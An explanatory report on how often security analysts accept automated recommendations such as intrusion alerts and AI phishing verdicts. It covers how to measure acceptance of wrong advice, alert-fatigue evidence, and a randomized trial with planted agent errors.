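# How often security operators follow automated recommendations, and with what error rates

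## What it means to follow a recommendation, and how errors are counted

Security operators are the people who act on security advice at work. They include analysts who investigate possible attacks, administrators who control access to systems, and engineers who configure servers. Software now produces much of this advice. For example, it labels an email as phishing, recommends disconnecting an infected laptop, or flags a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read. Some of this advice is wrong, and organizations generally rely on the operator to notice.

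It is hard to tell from the numbers organizations usually have how often operators notice a tool's errors. A company may know how often its operators agree with the tool and how accurate the tool is, but it can't work out from those two numbers alone how many of the tool's errors its operators miss.

### From detector to decision

Many of these decisions fall to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research organization MITRE, describes detecting, analyzing and responding to security incidents as the SOC's job.

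Detectors raise an alert when they find either a signature, which is a pattern that known attacks leave behind, or an anomaly, which is activity that is unusual for a given user or machine. A central logging system gathers the alerts into a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts usually divide the work from there. Tier 1 analysts do the triage, which is the first decision on whether to close an alert as harmless or investigate it. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that Tier 1 passes on. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for intruders whom no alert has revealed. If the attack is real, a response follows, such as resetting a password or blocking an address.

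Software can offer a recommendation at any point along this path. The simplest recommendation is a verdict, "malicious" or "harmless". Software can also propose an action to contain a suspected attack, such as isolating a server. Outside the alert queue, it may propose a settings change to an administrator, such as withdrawing a permission that an employee has not used for months. An AI agent, which can use tools as well as answer questions, may use a permission prompt to request a person's approval for a single command before running it.

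The consequences of accepting a bad recommendation depend on its type, and they affect which errors can be counted. If an analyst isolates a healthy server, its users complain within minutes and the error is recorded. If the analyst accepts a wrong verdict of "harmless", the alert closes, perhaps nobody looks at it again, and someone discovers the error only when the attacker does damage, if at all. Errors in settings changes are also hard to define. Whether a permission is excessive depends on what the employee will need next month, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the advice was right.

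All of these recommendations fall between manual work and full automation, and analysts may not much like that arrangement. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred to do a task entirely themselves or leave it entirely to the machine, and few wanted to share it. These are stated preferences, and analysts may behave differently when they have a full queue.

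### Four quantities

Suppose that a tool makes many recommendations and that a share *a* of them is right. The acceptance rate, *A*, is the share of all recommendations that operators follow. It mixes two quantities that pull in opposite directions for safety: the acceptance of right advice, *R*, which should be high, and wrong-advice acceptance, *W*, which should be low. The relation between them is simple bookkeeping:

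*A* = *a* · *R* + (1 − *a*) · *W*

The first term is the share of recommendations that are right and followed, and the second is the share that are wrong and followed. Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time and operators accept 97% of its recommendations, which is close to the rate at which people approve an AI coding agent's commands. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 980 are right and 20 are wrong, and two operators who behave very differently could both fit these numbers.

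| | Rejects about half the errors | Rejects no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 980 | about 960 (*R* = 0.98) | about 950 (*R* = 0.969) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | about 10 (*W* = 0.48) | 20 (*W* = 1) |
| All recommendations accepted, of 1,000 | 970 (*A* = 0.97) | 970 (*A* = 0.97) |

Even a small error in measuring *R* makes *W* hard to estimate. The identity rearranges to *W* = (*A* − *a* · *R*) / (1 − *a*), and the denominator here is 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in *R* changes the calculated *W* by 49 points. The problem gets worse as tools improve, because less of the advice is wrong and *A* depends almost entirely on *R*.

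Measuring *W* requires examining the wrong recommendations directly, either by planting errors or by establishing the truth of each case afterwards. A precise estimate also requires many cases. If operators accept 10 of the 20 errors in the example, the 95% confidence interval for *W* runs from about 30% to 70%.

Studies of people working with AI have the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Eight reported an agreement fraction, which is another name for the acceptance rate, and eight reported a switch fraction, the share of decisions that people changed after seeing the advice. Neither figure shows whether the agreement or the change was correct. To determine that, researchers need to know for each decision whether the person's own first answer, the advice, and the final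 answer were right, which gives eight possible combinations.

In one of the eight cases, a person starts with the wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice, and keeps it. Raees and Papangelis point out that the traditional way of counting records this as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. A fourth quantity, the change from the unaided baseline, deals with this case. The baseline is how often people make the same decision without a recommendation.

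*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, but none came from security operations. In about a third of cases, the person's own answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right in such a disagreement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their own answer 80% of the time and accepted the wrong advice 20% of the time.

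The 20% covers only people who had started from the right answer. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases. People had correctly disagreed with it in 13%, and in the remaining 10% or so they had made the same mistake on their own. If those people kept their answer, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, then people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in a little over half of the cases where it erred. *W* is therefore 20% or about 55%, depending on the denominator, and most of the errors counted in the larger figure would have occurred without any AI. A published rate of how often people followed wrong advice means little unless the reader knows which denominator it uses.

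Berger and colleagues also use signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells two kinds of event apart, to separate two reasons for a poor result. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is zero for a person who follows right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias is *c* = −½ [*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*)], and it is positive for a person who tends to reject advice regardless of its quality. The pooled figures of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so these people were reluctant to take advice and not very good at telling which advice to take. Urging operators to be more skeptical raises *c* but can leave *d′* unchanged.

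Such results may not carry over to a SOC, for two reasons. First, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Second, 20 of the 22 asked participants to decide before seeing the advice, which makes the baseline easy to record, but an analyst usually sees the tool's severity score along with the alert. People seem to defend an answer they have committed to, so this design may understate how often working analysts follow a wrong recommendation.

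*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a coarser approach, which skips the separate rates and compares the joint accuracy of person and tool with that of the person alone. One argument for this approach is that accuracy can improve even when *W* is high. If an analyst who is right 90% of the time unaided starts to blindly follow a tool that is right 98% of the time, the analyst's accuracy rises by eight percentage points while *W* goes to 1. If all errors are equally serious, blind acceptance is an improvement despite the high *W*.

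The argument is weaker in security than in most fields because an adversary can influence which cases arise. An attacker who discovers what kinds of cases the tool gets wrong will send more of them. The tool's accuracy on those cases is close to zero, even if its average accuracy is high, so the only remaining protection depends on how often people reject its wrong advice.

### How many alarms are real

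The accuracy *a* is itself slippery, because it depends on how common attacks are as well as on the quality of the detector. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the few errors among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick. The same reasoning, Bayes' theorem, gives the share of alarms that are real:

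P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) · P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) · P(alarm | attack) + P(harmless) · P(alarm | harmless)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(alarm | attack) is the detection rate, and P(alarm | harmless) is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off the detector.

Suppose 0.1% of events are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 events, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 9%.

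Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, here 9%. Recall is the share of real positives that the detector finds, here 99%. The phrase "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous, since people use it both for the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, here 1%, and for the share of alarms that are false, here 91%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this detector because it classifies 99.0% of events correctly, while a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

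Axelsson's scenario was harsher. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion record would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, while keeping perfect detection but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to around 2%. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. He assumed the intrusion rate, but the imbalance persists. Ndichu and colleagues cite a recent measurement in one large SOC that tied about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks.

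A tool therefore has no single *a*. In the worked example, a verdict of "attack" is right 9% of the time and a verdict of "harmless" more than 99.99% of the time, because nearly everything is harmless. An acceptance rate that pools both kinds of verdict will look excellent if operators accept every "harmless" verdict, including the one wrongly given to a real attack.

Axelsson suspected that a stream of mostly false alarms would lead operators to ignore all of them, even when there were few enough to check. Nobody had yet run experiments on operators in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of power stations and other industrial plants. Those suggested to him that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

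Security staff now call the problem alert fatigue, the loss of attention and care that follows a long run of mostly false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues define it formally using three measurements: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. Fatigue is present when at least one of these exceeds a tolerance set by each site, so two SOCs that both report alert fatigue may be describing quite different conditions.

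### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence. It leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by disabling an innocent employee's account because a tool labeled it compromised. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the tool gave no advice, for example when an analyst assumes there is no threat because the detector raised no alert.

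The identity above covers only errors of commission, because *A*, *R* and *W* all describe recommendations that a tool made. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations doesn't record attacks that the tool never mentioned, so an organization whose analysts never accept wrong advice could still have a serious omission problem. To find it, someone must learn of the missed attacks from another source and then ask whether analysts would have caught them without the tool.

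Psychologists long treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a common explanation based on attention. They found that complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Triage fits that description rather well, since an analyst who checks one verdict thoroughly has less attention for the rest of the queue.

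*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews 48 articles on automation and its effects on SOC analysts. It recommends, among other things, that tools display two separate figures: their reliability over time and their confidence in each recommendation. Both figures are useful because a tool with an excellent record can still give a low-confidence recommendation on a particular alert, and an analyst who knows only the record has no reason to check that alert more carefully.

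The opposite error is to ignore good advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Disuse results in a low *R* and can occur in the same workplace as automation bias. Tilbury and Flowerday note in a companion review, *Humans and Automation: Augmenting Security Operation Centers* (2024), that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts. They link this to bias and complacency, but an analyst who ignores a correct alarm is rejecting correct advice, and long experience of false alarms would explain that at least as well. In the worked example, an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 91% of the time but miss every attack.

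For the same reason, a high *W* does not by itself prove automation bias. An operator who checks the evidence, is misled by it, and accepts wrong advice adds as much to *W* as one who approves the advice unread. Distinguishing the two requires a record of what the operator looked at before deciding, or a comparison with what similar operators decide on the same case without seeing a recommendation.

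## Intrusion alerts when most alarms are false

An intrusion alert is a recommendation to investigate, which an analyst follows or rejects at triage. Many alerts are never opened, so they are neither followed nor rejected. An attack can get through whether an analyst wrongly closes a true alert or nobody opens it, but the remedies differ. Better evidence or training might help prevent wrong closures, whereas alerts usually go unopened because the team ran out of time.

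Many people in the field share Axelsson's suspicion that false alarms lead analysts to ignore the true ones. There is good evidence that most alarms are false, but much less evidence that this is why attacks go unnoticed.

### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers (SOCs) and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of which monitor other organizations' networks for a fee. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently report attacks that did not happen, and two disagreed. Ten respondents gave widely varying figures from their own work. One found one actual threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

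The 99% in the title is an estimate from a single interviewee, a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The analyst added that the team still had to look at them.

The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two things. In an actual false alarm, the tool reports an attack although nothing relevant to security has happened. The analysts said that more often the tool correctly detects the activity it looks for, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One interviewee called this a benign trigger. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run old versions. Some cases are hard to classify. One SOC had a customer that sold a folding table, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The rule did match the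 words, but the analyst who described the case considered the rule poor.

A better detector will not remove benign triggers, because the detector is working correctly. To dismiss them, operators need to know the organization, such as which servers are old and who is allowed to scan the network. The interviewees who worked for outside providers often lacked that knowledge because they depended on what the customer chose to share.

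Analysts also escalate or dismiss alerts for reasons that have little to do with whether they believe them. An engineer at one outside provider said that analysts pass many alarms to customers as a precaution. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissal. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers and did not design the survey for statistical inference, so its percentages are not industry rates.

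### Four years of alerts in one SOC

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured what the interviewees had described. They analyzed 115.6 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a University of Illinois research facility with a nine-member SOC.

In the later part of the period, December 2020 to July 2022, the network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. A router handled 45% of them automatically, for example by blocking the address responsible, which left about 13,800 a day. Even if all nine people had worked every day and done nothing else, each would have had about 1,500 alerts a day to judge, which would take 25 hours at one minute per alert.

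The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from this later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3.9 million | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 23.7% |

About 2.7 million of the benign triggers came from outside firms testing the center's defenses with its agreement, and another 2.6 million were alerts about failures in the logging system. The researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only when they had clear evidence, so 48.9% is a minimum.

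How many of these alerts were correct depends on what counts as correct. The share was 0.01% if only successful attacks count, at least 27% if failed attempts also count, and at least 76% if benign triggers count as well.

The 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite depends heavily on one attack. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of them. Without that attack, the share would have been about 0.0001%. The number of alerts is therefore a poor guide to how many separate chances analysts had to catch an attack.

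The intruder in that attack entered a database in November 2021 through an account with no password. The monitor raised its first alert at 3:44 a.m., when the captured server began scanning outside computers. An analyst recognized the attack and cut off the server at 7:11 a.m., almost three and a half hours later. Either fatigue or staffing might explain the delay. The SOC has fewer people at night, and it discovered more of its attacks between 8 and 10 a.m. than at other times.

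Yang and colleagues also traced all 11 successful attacks that the SOC recorded during the four years. The network monitor detected seven. It raised no relevant alert for the other four, which came to light through account owners or other parties, so analysts could not have caught them by reviewing alerts more carefully. The researchers describe no case in which an analyst examined an alert about one of the break-ins and dismissed it. However, they could study only discovered attacks, and some of the 3.4 million unexplained alerts may have come from others.

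The automatic router acts on every alert that matches its rules, so its results can be compared with human judgment. About 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, including scans by the hired testers. The center is an open research network that accepts connections worldwide, so a company with a closed network may see a different mix of alerts.

AI coding agents have since become a new source of benign triggers, because they open command shells and read stored passwords during ordinary work, much as an intruder would. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) presents a security vendor's review of 16.9 million alerts, of which about 73,000 involved AI tools. The vendor classified 94.1% of those as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks such as an agent running with its safeguards switched off, and 0.02% as real attacks. The number of alerts involving AI tools rose by 685%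 between February and June 2026.

### What happened when researchers varied the false-alarm rate

None of these measurements shows how analysts would have behaved with fewer false alarms. Layman and Roden (2023) tested this in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the university's security office and two security courses. Each volunteer played a junior analyst who had to escalate or dismiss alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins.

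Layman and Roden randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 50%, while the other saw 7 true and 43 false alarms, a rate of 86%. Everyone had a guide to judging the alarms, which listed typical travel times and signs of a harmless login. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right. They excluded one participant who failed an attention check, which left 51.

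| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms escalated (calculated from the means) | about 28% | about 23% |
| Escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of true alarms escalated was not. The precision figures do not support Layman and Roden's conclusion that a detector with a 50% false-alarm rate would make analysts substantially more accurate, because the base rate alone accounts for the drop in precision. If the second group had treated each kind of alarm as the first group did, it would have escalated 78% of its seven true alarms and 28% of its 43 false ones, or about 5.5 and 12. Its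 precision would then have been about 31%, close to the observed 33%. The second group in fact escalated a slightly smaller share of its false alarms than the first.

The same arithmetic affects the acceptance rate. The first group escalated about 53% of its alarms and the second about 29%. Both groups told true alarms from false ones about equally well, but a manager who saw only these rates might think the second group had stopped trusting the detector.

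The experiment gives no clear sign that participants ignored true alarms. The mean share of true alarms escalated was nine points lower in the second group, but the median was slightly higher, at 86% against 83%. Each participant had only seven true alarms, so a single mistake changed their score by 14 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In an earlier account of this work, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) suggested that excess alarms might improve detection, because analysts learn what normal activity looks like.

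The design also gave participants little chance to neglect alarms, since they had to record a decision on every one and the session lasted about an hour. The results may not apply to an analyst who has seen false alarms for two years and can leave the rest of the queue until the next day.

### Alerts that nobody opens

Figures on unaddressed alerts come mostly from surveys that security vendors run or commission. Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and security decision-makers. According to TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026), their organizations received an average of 2,992 alerts a day, down from 3,832 a year earlier, and left 63% unaddressed.

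Other vendors have published similar figures. CIO Dive reports on a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, conducted for Crogl, an AI company. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) presents a survey of 300 security professionals by the research firm Omdia. Andesite's *Research survey reveals that SOC teams are unable to investigate 45%* draws on a survey by 451 Research. Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, ran its own survey twice and published the results in *AI SOC Adoption Trends* (2025) and *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026).

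| Survey | Description of the alerts | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI | Unaddressed | 63% |
| Ponemon for Crogl | Not detected and investigated | 63% |
| Andesite | Team unable to investigate | 45% |
| Microsoft | Uninvestigated | 42% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | Never investigated | 40% |
| Kohgadai, 2026 | Uninvestigated | 28% |

All of these companies sell products that promise to reduce the backlog, and the figures are respondents' estimates, not counts from alert logs. The range from 28% to 63% is probably due partly to differences in wording and in who answered. "Unaddressed" is especially vague. *Why Cyber Resilience is Lagging in the AI Era* (Kimbrel, 2026), written for Vectra AI, says that defenders can deal with just over a third of their daily alerts. Nobody may have opened the others, or an analyst may have glanced at them and moved on. One respondent might also count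 an alert that software blocked automatically as unaddressed, while another might count it as handled.

None of the surveys gives a separate rate for alerts that analysts opened and wrongly dismissed. Prophet's 2026 survey comes closest to measuring the consequences. In it, 60% of 250 respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter, meaning that it put customer data at risk or threatened to disrupt the business. That figure doesn't separate alerts that analysts misjudged from those they never assessed. In the same survey, 40% of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Counts of neglected alerts omit any activity that a disabled rule would have flagged.

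Leaving 63% of alerts unopened doesn't mean that SOCs miss 63% of the attacks their tools detect, because teams tend to open the alerts that look most serious. The unopened alerts contain few attacks if the severity scores are good, but may contain many if the scores are poor. Intezer, which sells software that investigates every alert, estimates in *Alert fatigue is costing you* that a typical organization with 450,000 alerts a year leaves about 50 real threats uninvestigated. The estimate is based on its customers' data and relies on Intezer's own software to decide which threats were real. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), which discusses the same data, points out that a team that never investigates its low-severity alerts won't discover the attacks among them. The team therefore has no way to learn that its severity scores are wrong.

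### Do false alarms cause missed attacks?

The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is a standard example of an ignored alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware-detection system from FireEye a few months earlier. The system detected the attackers' malware and alerted Target's SOC in Bangalore, which escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis SOC took no action, and the attackers stole customers' card data. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

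One team followed the recommendation and the next did not, but false alarms may not have been the reason. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the alarm might have been met with skepticism, and we can't tell from a single breach whether Minneapolis would have acted if there had been fewer false alarms before it.

Their interviews and the vendors' surveys show that analysts find false alarms tedious and that many alerts go uninvestigated, but neither compares similar analysts who faced different false-alarm rates. The Illinois data cover one SOC with an enormous number of alerts and no quieter SOC for comparison.

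There is experimental evidence that an alarm system's reliability affects how operators respond, though much of it comes from outside security. Layman and Roden review studies in which researchers told operators that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators responded to roughly that share of alarms. If they could not tell which alarms were true, those who responded to 25% would have missed about three-quarters of the real ones. When operators had no means of checking an alarm, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. When they could check, unreliable systems made them check more often and respond more slowly.

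This may explain why Layman and Roden found that participants decided more slowly but did not clearly miss more true alarms. Their participants had a guide and all the relevant facts on the screen. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed complained of alarms that came without an explanation or information about the network. Their situation is closer to the condition in which operators ignore everything.

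Working analysts may also check less than their accuracy suggests. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own SOC (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% combines true and false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often they missed attacks.

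Layman and Roden describe two further experiments that are more directly about security. Dutt and colleagues (2012) trained one group on simulated intrusion alarms of which 52% were true and another on alarms of which 12% were true, then tested both on a set with 32%. The group trained on mostly false alarms caught fewer of the real threats. Both groups took the same test, so their training must have caused the difference, although the reason may be too little practice with real attacks more than fatigue or distrust. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, with a marked effect only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Their participants were searching for attacks, not judging a detector's alarms, so the result shows the effect of rare attacks rather than of false alarms. Real attacks were far rarer than 1% in the Illinois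 data, and only 86% of alarms were false in Layman and Roden's harsher condition.

False alarms can also cause missed attacks by using up analysts' time, even if analysts trust their tools as much as before. In Layman and Roden's experiment, the group with more false alarms took an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm, against 15.6 for the other group. At that pace an analyst gets through 27% fewer alarms in a shift. Real investigations take far longer. Kohgadai reports a survey average of 75 minutes for a thorough one, which allows about six in an eight-hour day. The median organization in that survey received roughly 100 alerts a day, so it would need about 16 analysts on duty to investigate them all thoroughly.

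## A trial in which analysts were given wrong verdicts on phishing emails

In 2025 Microsoft ran a trial that directly measured how often analysts accept wrong advice. One group saw verdicts that included planted errors, and a second group judged the same cases without advice. The cases were emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. A large company may receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and most are about harmless emails.

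*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, an AI agent that labels each reported email malicious or harmless and writes a short explanation. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft.

### Two planted errors in every queue

Bono started with 93 emails, drawn at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors for participants to accept or reject. For ten of the malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to harmless and substituted a generic explanation. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono similarly changed the verdict on five harmless emails to malicious.

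Each participant judged 25 emails. Four malicious and 19 harmless emails had correct verdicts, one malicious email had a false "harmless" verdict, and one harmless email had a false "malicious" verdict. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples.

Bono randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The 52 people in the unaided group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the informed group saw the verdicts and explanations, with the five emails labeled malicious first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order as the informed group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that software had sorted them.

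Bono told the informed group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and about 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. These figures exactly match the agent's accuracy on the queue (four of five and 19 of 20), so this group knew more about their tool's reliability than many working analysts do.

Every analyst could open screenshots, the text of the email, a list of its links and cleaned copies of any attachments. They then had to choose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. Identifying an attack earned four points and identifying a harmless email earned one. The best performers on speed and accuracy combined received $85, while those who completed the task in good faith but ranked below the top 30% received $35.

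### Which verdicts changed people's decisions

The table shows how often participants reached the same answer as the agent. The unaided group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its rate of agreement is the baseline.

| Agent's verdict | Informed group agreed | Unaided group gave the same answer | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
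| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups really behaved alike. By the usual standard of 0.05, only verdicts of "harmless" had a clear effect.

The agent's wrong verdicts added more errors when they called phishing emails harmless than when they called harmless emails malicious. The informed group accepted 46% of the wrong harmless verdicts, while the unaided group missed only 17% of the same attacks. The agent therefore accounts for about 29 of the 46 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds of the informed group's misses. The informed group accepted more of the wrong malicious verdicts (54%), but nearly half of the unaided group also mistook those harmless emails for phishing.

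The harmless verdicts seem to have affected people's willingness to dismiss an email more than their ability to tell an attack from a harmless message. In signal detection terms, discrimination (*d′*) differed little, at about 1.2 in the informed group and 1.3 in the unaided group, while the bias toward rejecting the verdict (*c*) fell from about 0.3 to −0.5. These values are approximate because they come from group averages.

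Some of that shift was reasonable, so automation bias need not explain all 29 points. A correct "malicious" scored four times as much as a correct "harmless", so calling an email malicious was the better choice only if the chance of an attack was above one in five. An email with a harmless verdict had only a one-in-twenty chance of being an attack. A participant who believed the accuracy figures should therefore have demanded stronger evidence before overruling the agent, and would have missed more attacks as a result.

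### How many false alarms is a missed attack worth?

The harmless verdicts helped participants with harmless emails and hurt them with attacks. Each queue contained 19 correct harmless verdicts and one wrong one, so the effects per queue are:

- false alarms avoided: 0.21 × 19 ≈ 4.0
- extra attacks missed: 0.29 × 1 = 0.29

Dividing the first by the second gives about 14, so seeing the "harmless" verdicts made the results worse only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the trial's four-to-one scoring, the verdicts were clearly useful, because participants gained about four points per queue on harmless emails and lost about 1.2 on attacks.

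Bono chose the four-to-one ratio because misses do much more harm than false alarms, but the real ratio could be far higher. A false alarm may waste a few minutes or delay a legitimate message, whereas a successful phishing email can give an attacker an employee's password. The right ratio will vary with the organization and the email. For example, a fake parcel notice sent to an intern is less dangerous than a fake login page sent to an administrator.

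The break-even figure also depends on how often the harmless verdicts are right. If people respond to these verdicts as they did in the trial, the break-even is 0.72 (0.21 / 0.29) times the number of correct harmless verdicts for each wrong one. Attacks made up 20% of the trial's queues but about 12% of the original sample. At 12%, with the same precision and recall, there would be about 36 correct harmless verdicts for each wrong one, and the break-even would rise to 26 false alarms. If attackers learned to write emails that fool the agent, so that one harmless verdict in ten was wrong, the break-even would fall to between six and seven.

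The estimate is also imprecise, because each participant saw only one phishing email wrongly judged harmless. With groups of 56 and 52 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference is roughly 12 to 46 points. The break-even point could therefore be between about 9 and 32 false alarms, even without counting uncertainty in the other difference.

### Did analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts?

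Bono's summary states that the informed analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The paper's closing discussion omits "malicious" and states that analysts do not simply rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts. The results support the first statement better than the second.

Participants clearly used some judgment of their own when told an email was malicious, rejecting 46% of the wrong verdicts and 12% of the correct ones. However, the trial was too small to show that the wrong malicious verdicts had no influence. The measured error rate was six percentage points higher than the unaided group's, and the data are compatible with anything from about 13 points lower to 25 points higher.

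When the verdict was "harmless", the informed group agreed with it far more often than the unaided group did, whether it was right or wrong. Participants did not strictly rubber-stamp these verdicts, since they still overruled 14% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones. But the increase in agreement was large, and harmless verdicts made up 80% of the queue.

Bono also points out that the informed group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the unaided group, and suggests that they were using the verdicts to direct their attention. The order of the queue could also explain the difference, because the informed group saw most of the malicious emails first, when the task was still unfamiliar, while the unaided group saw them throughout. Order could also have affected the misses. The malicious email wrongly labeled harmless always came after the first five emails in the informed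 group's queue, when people may have been tired or hurrying to finish. Comparing the informed group with the third group, which had the same order but no verdicts, could separate the two explanations, but Bono compares these behavior results only with the unaided group.

### Closing harmless verdicts unseen

In Microsoft's product, analysts don't normally review emails that the agent judges harmless. In *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on the company's blog, cristinadagamah (2025) wrote that more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms in most organizations and that the agent resolves these automatically. Emails it judges malicious stay open for an analyst. Bono calls this practice the "resolve-benign protocol".

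The informed group nevertheless reviewed all 25 emails, which allowed Bono to calculate what would have happened if they had seen only the five labeled malicious. The rates in the earlier table give the following averages per queue:

| | No agent | Verdicts shown, all emails reviewed | Harmless verdicts closed unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails reviewed | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Attacks caught, of 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
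| False alarms, of 20 harmless emails | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Analyst time (approximate) | 57 minutes | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |

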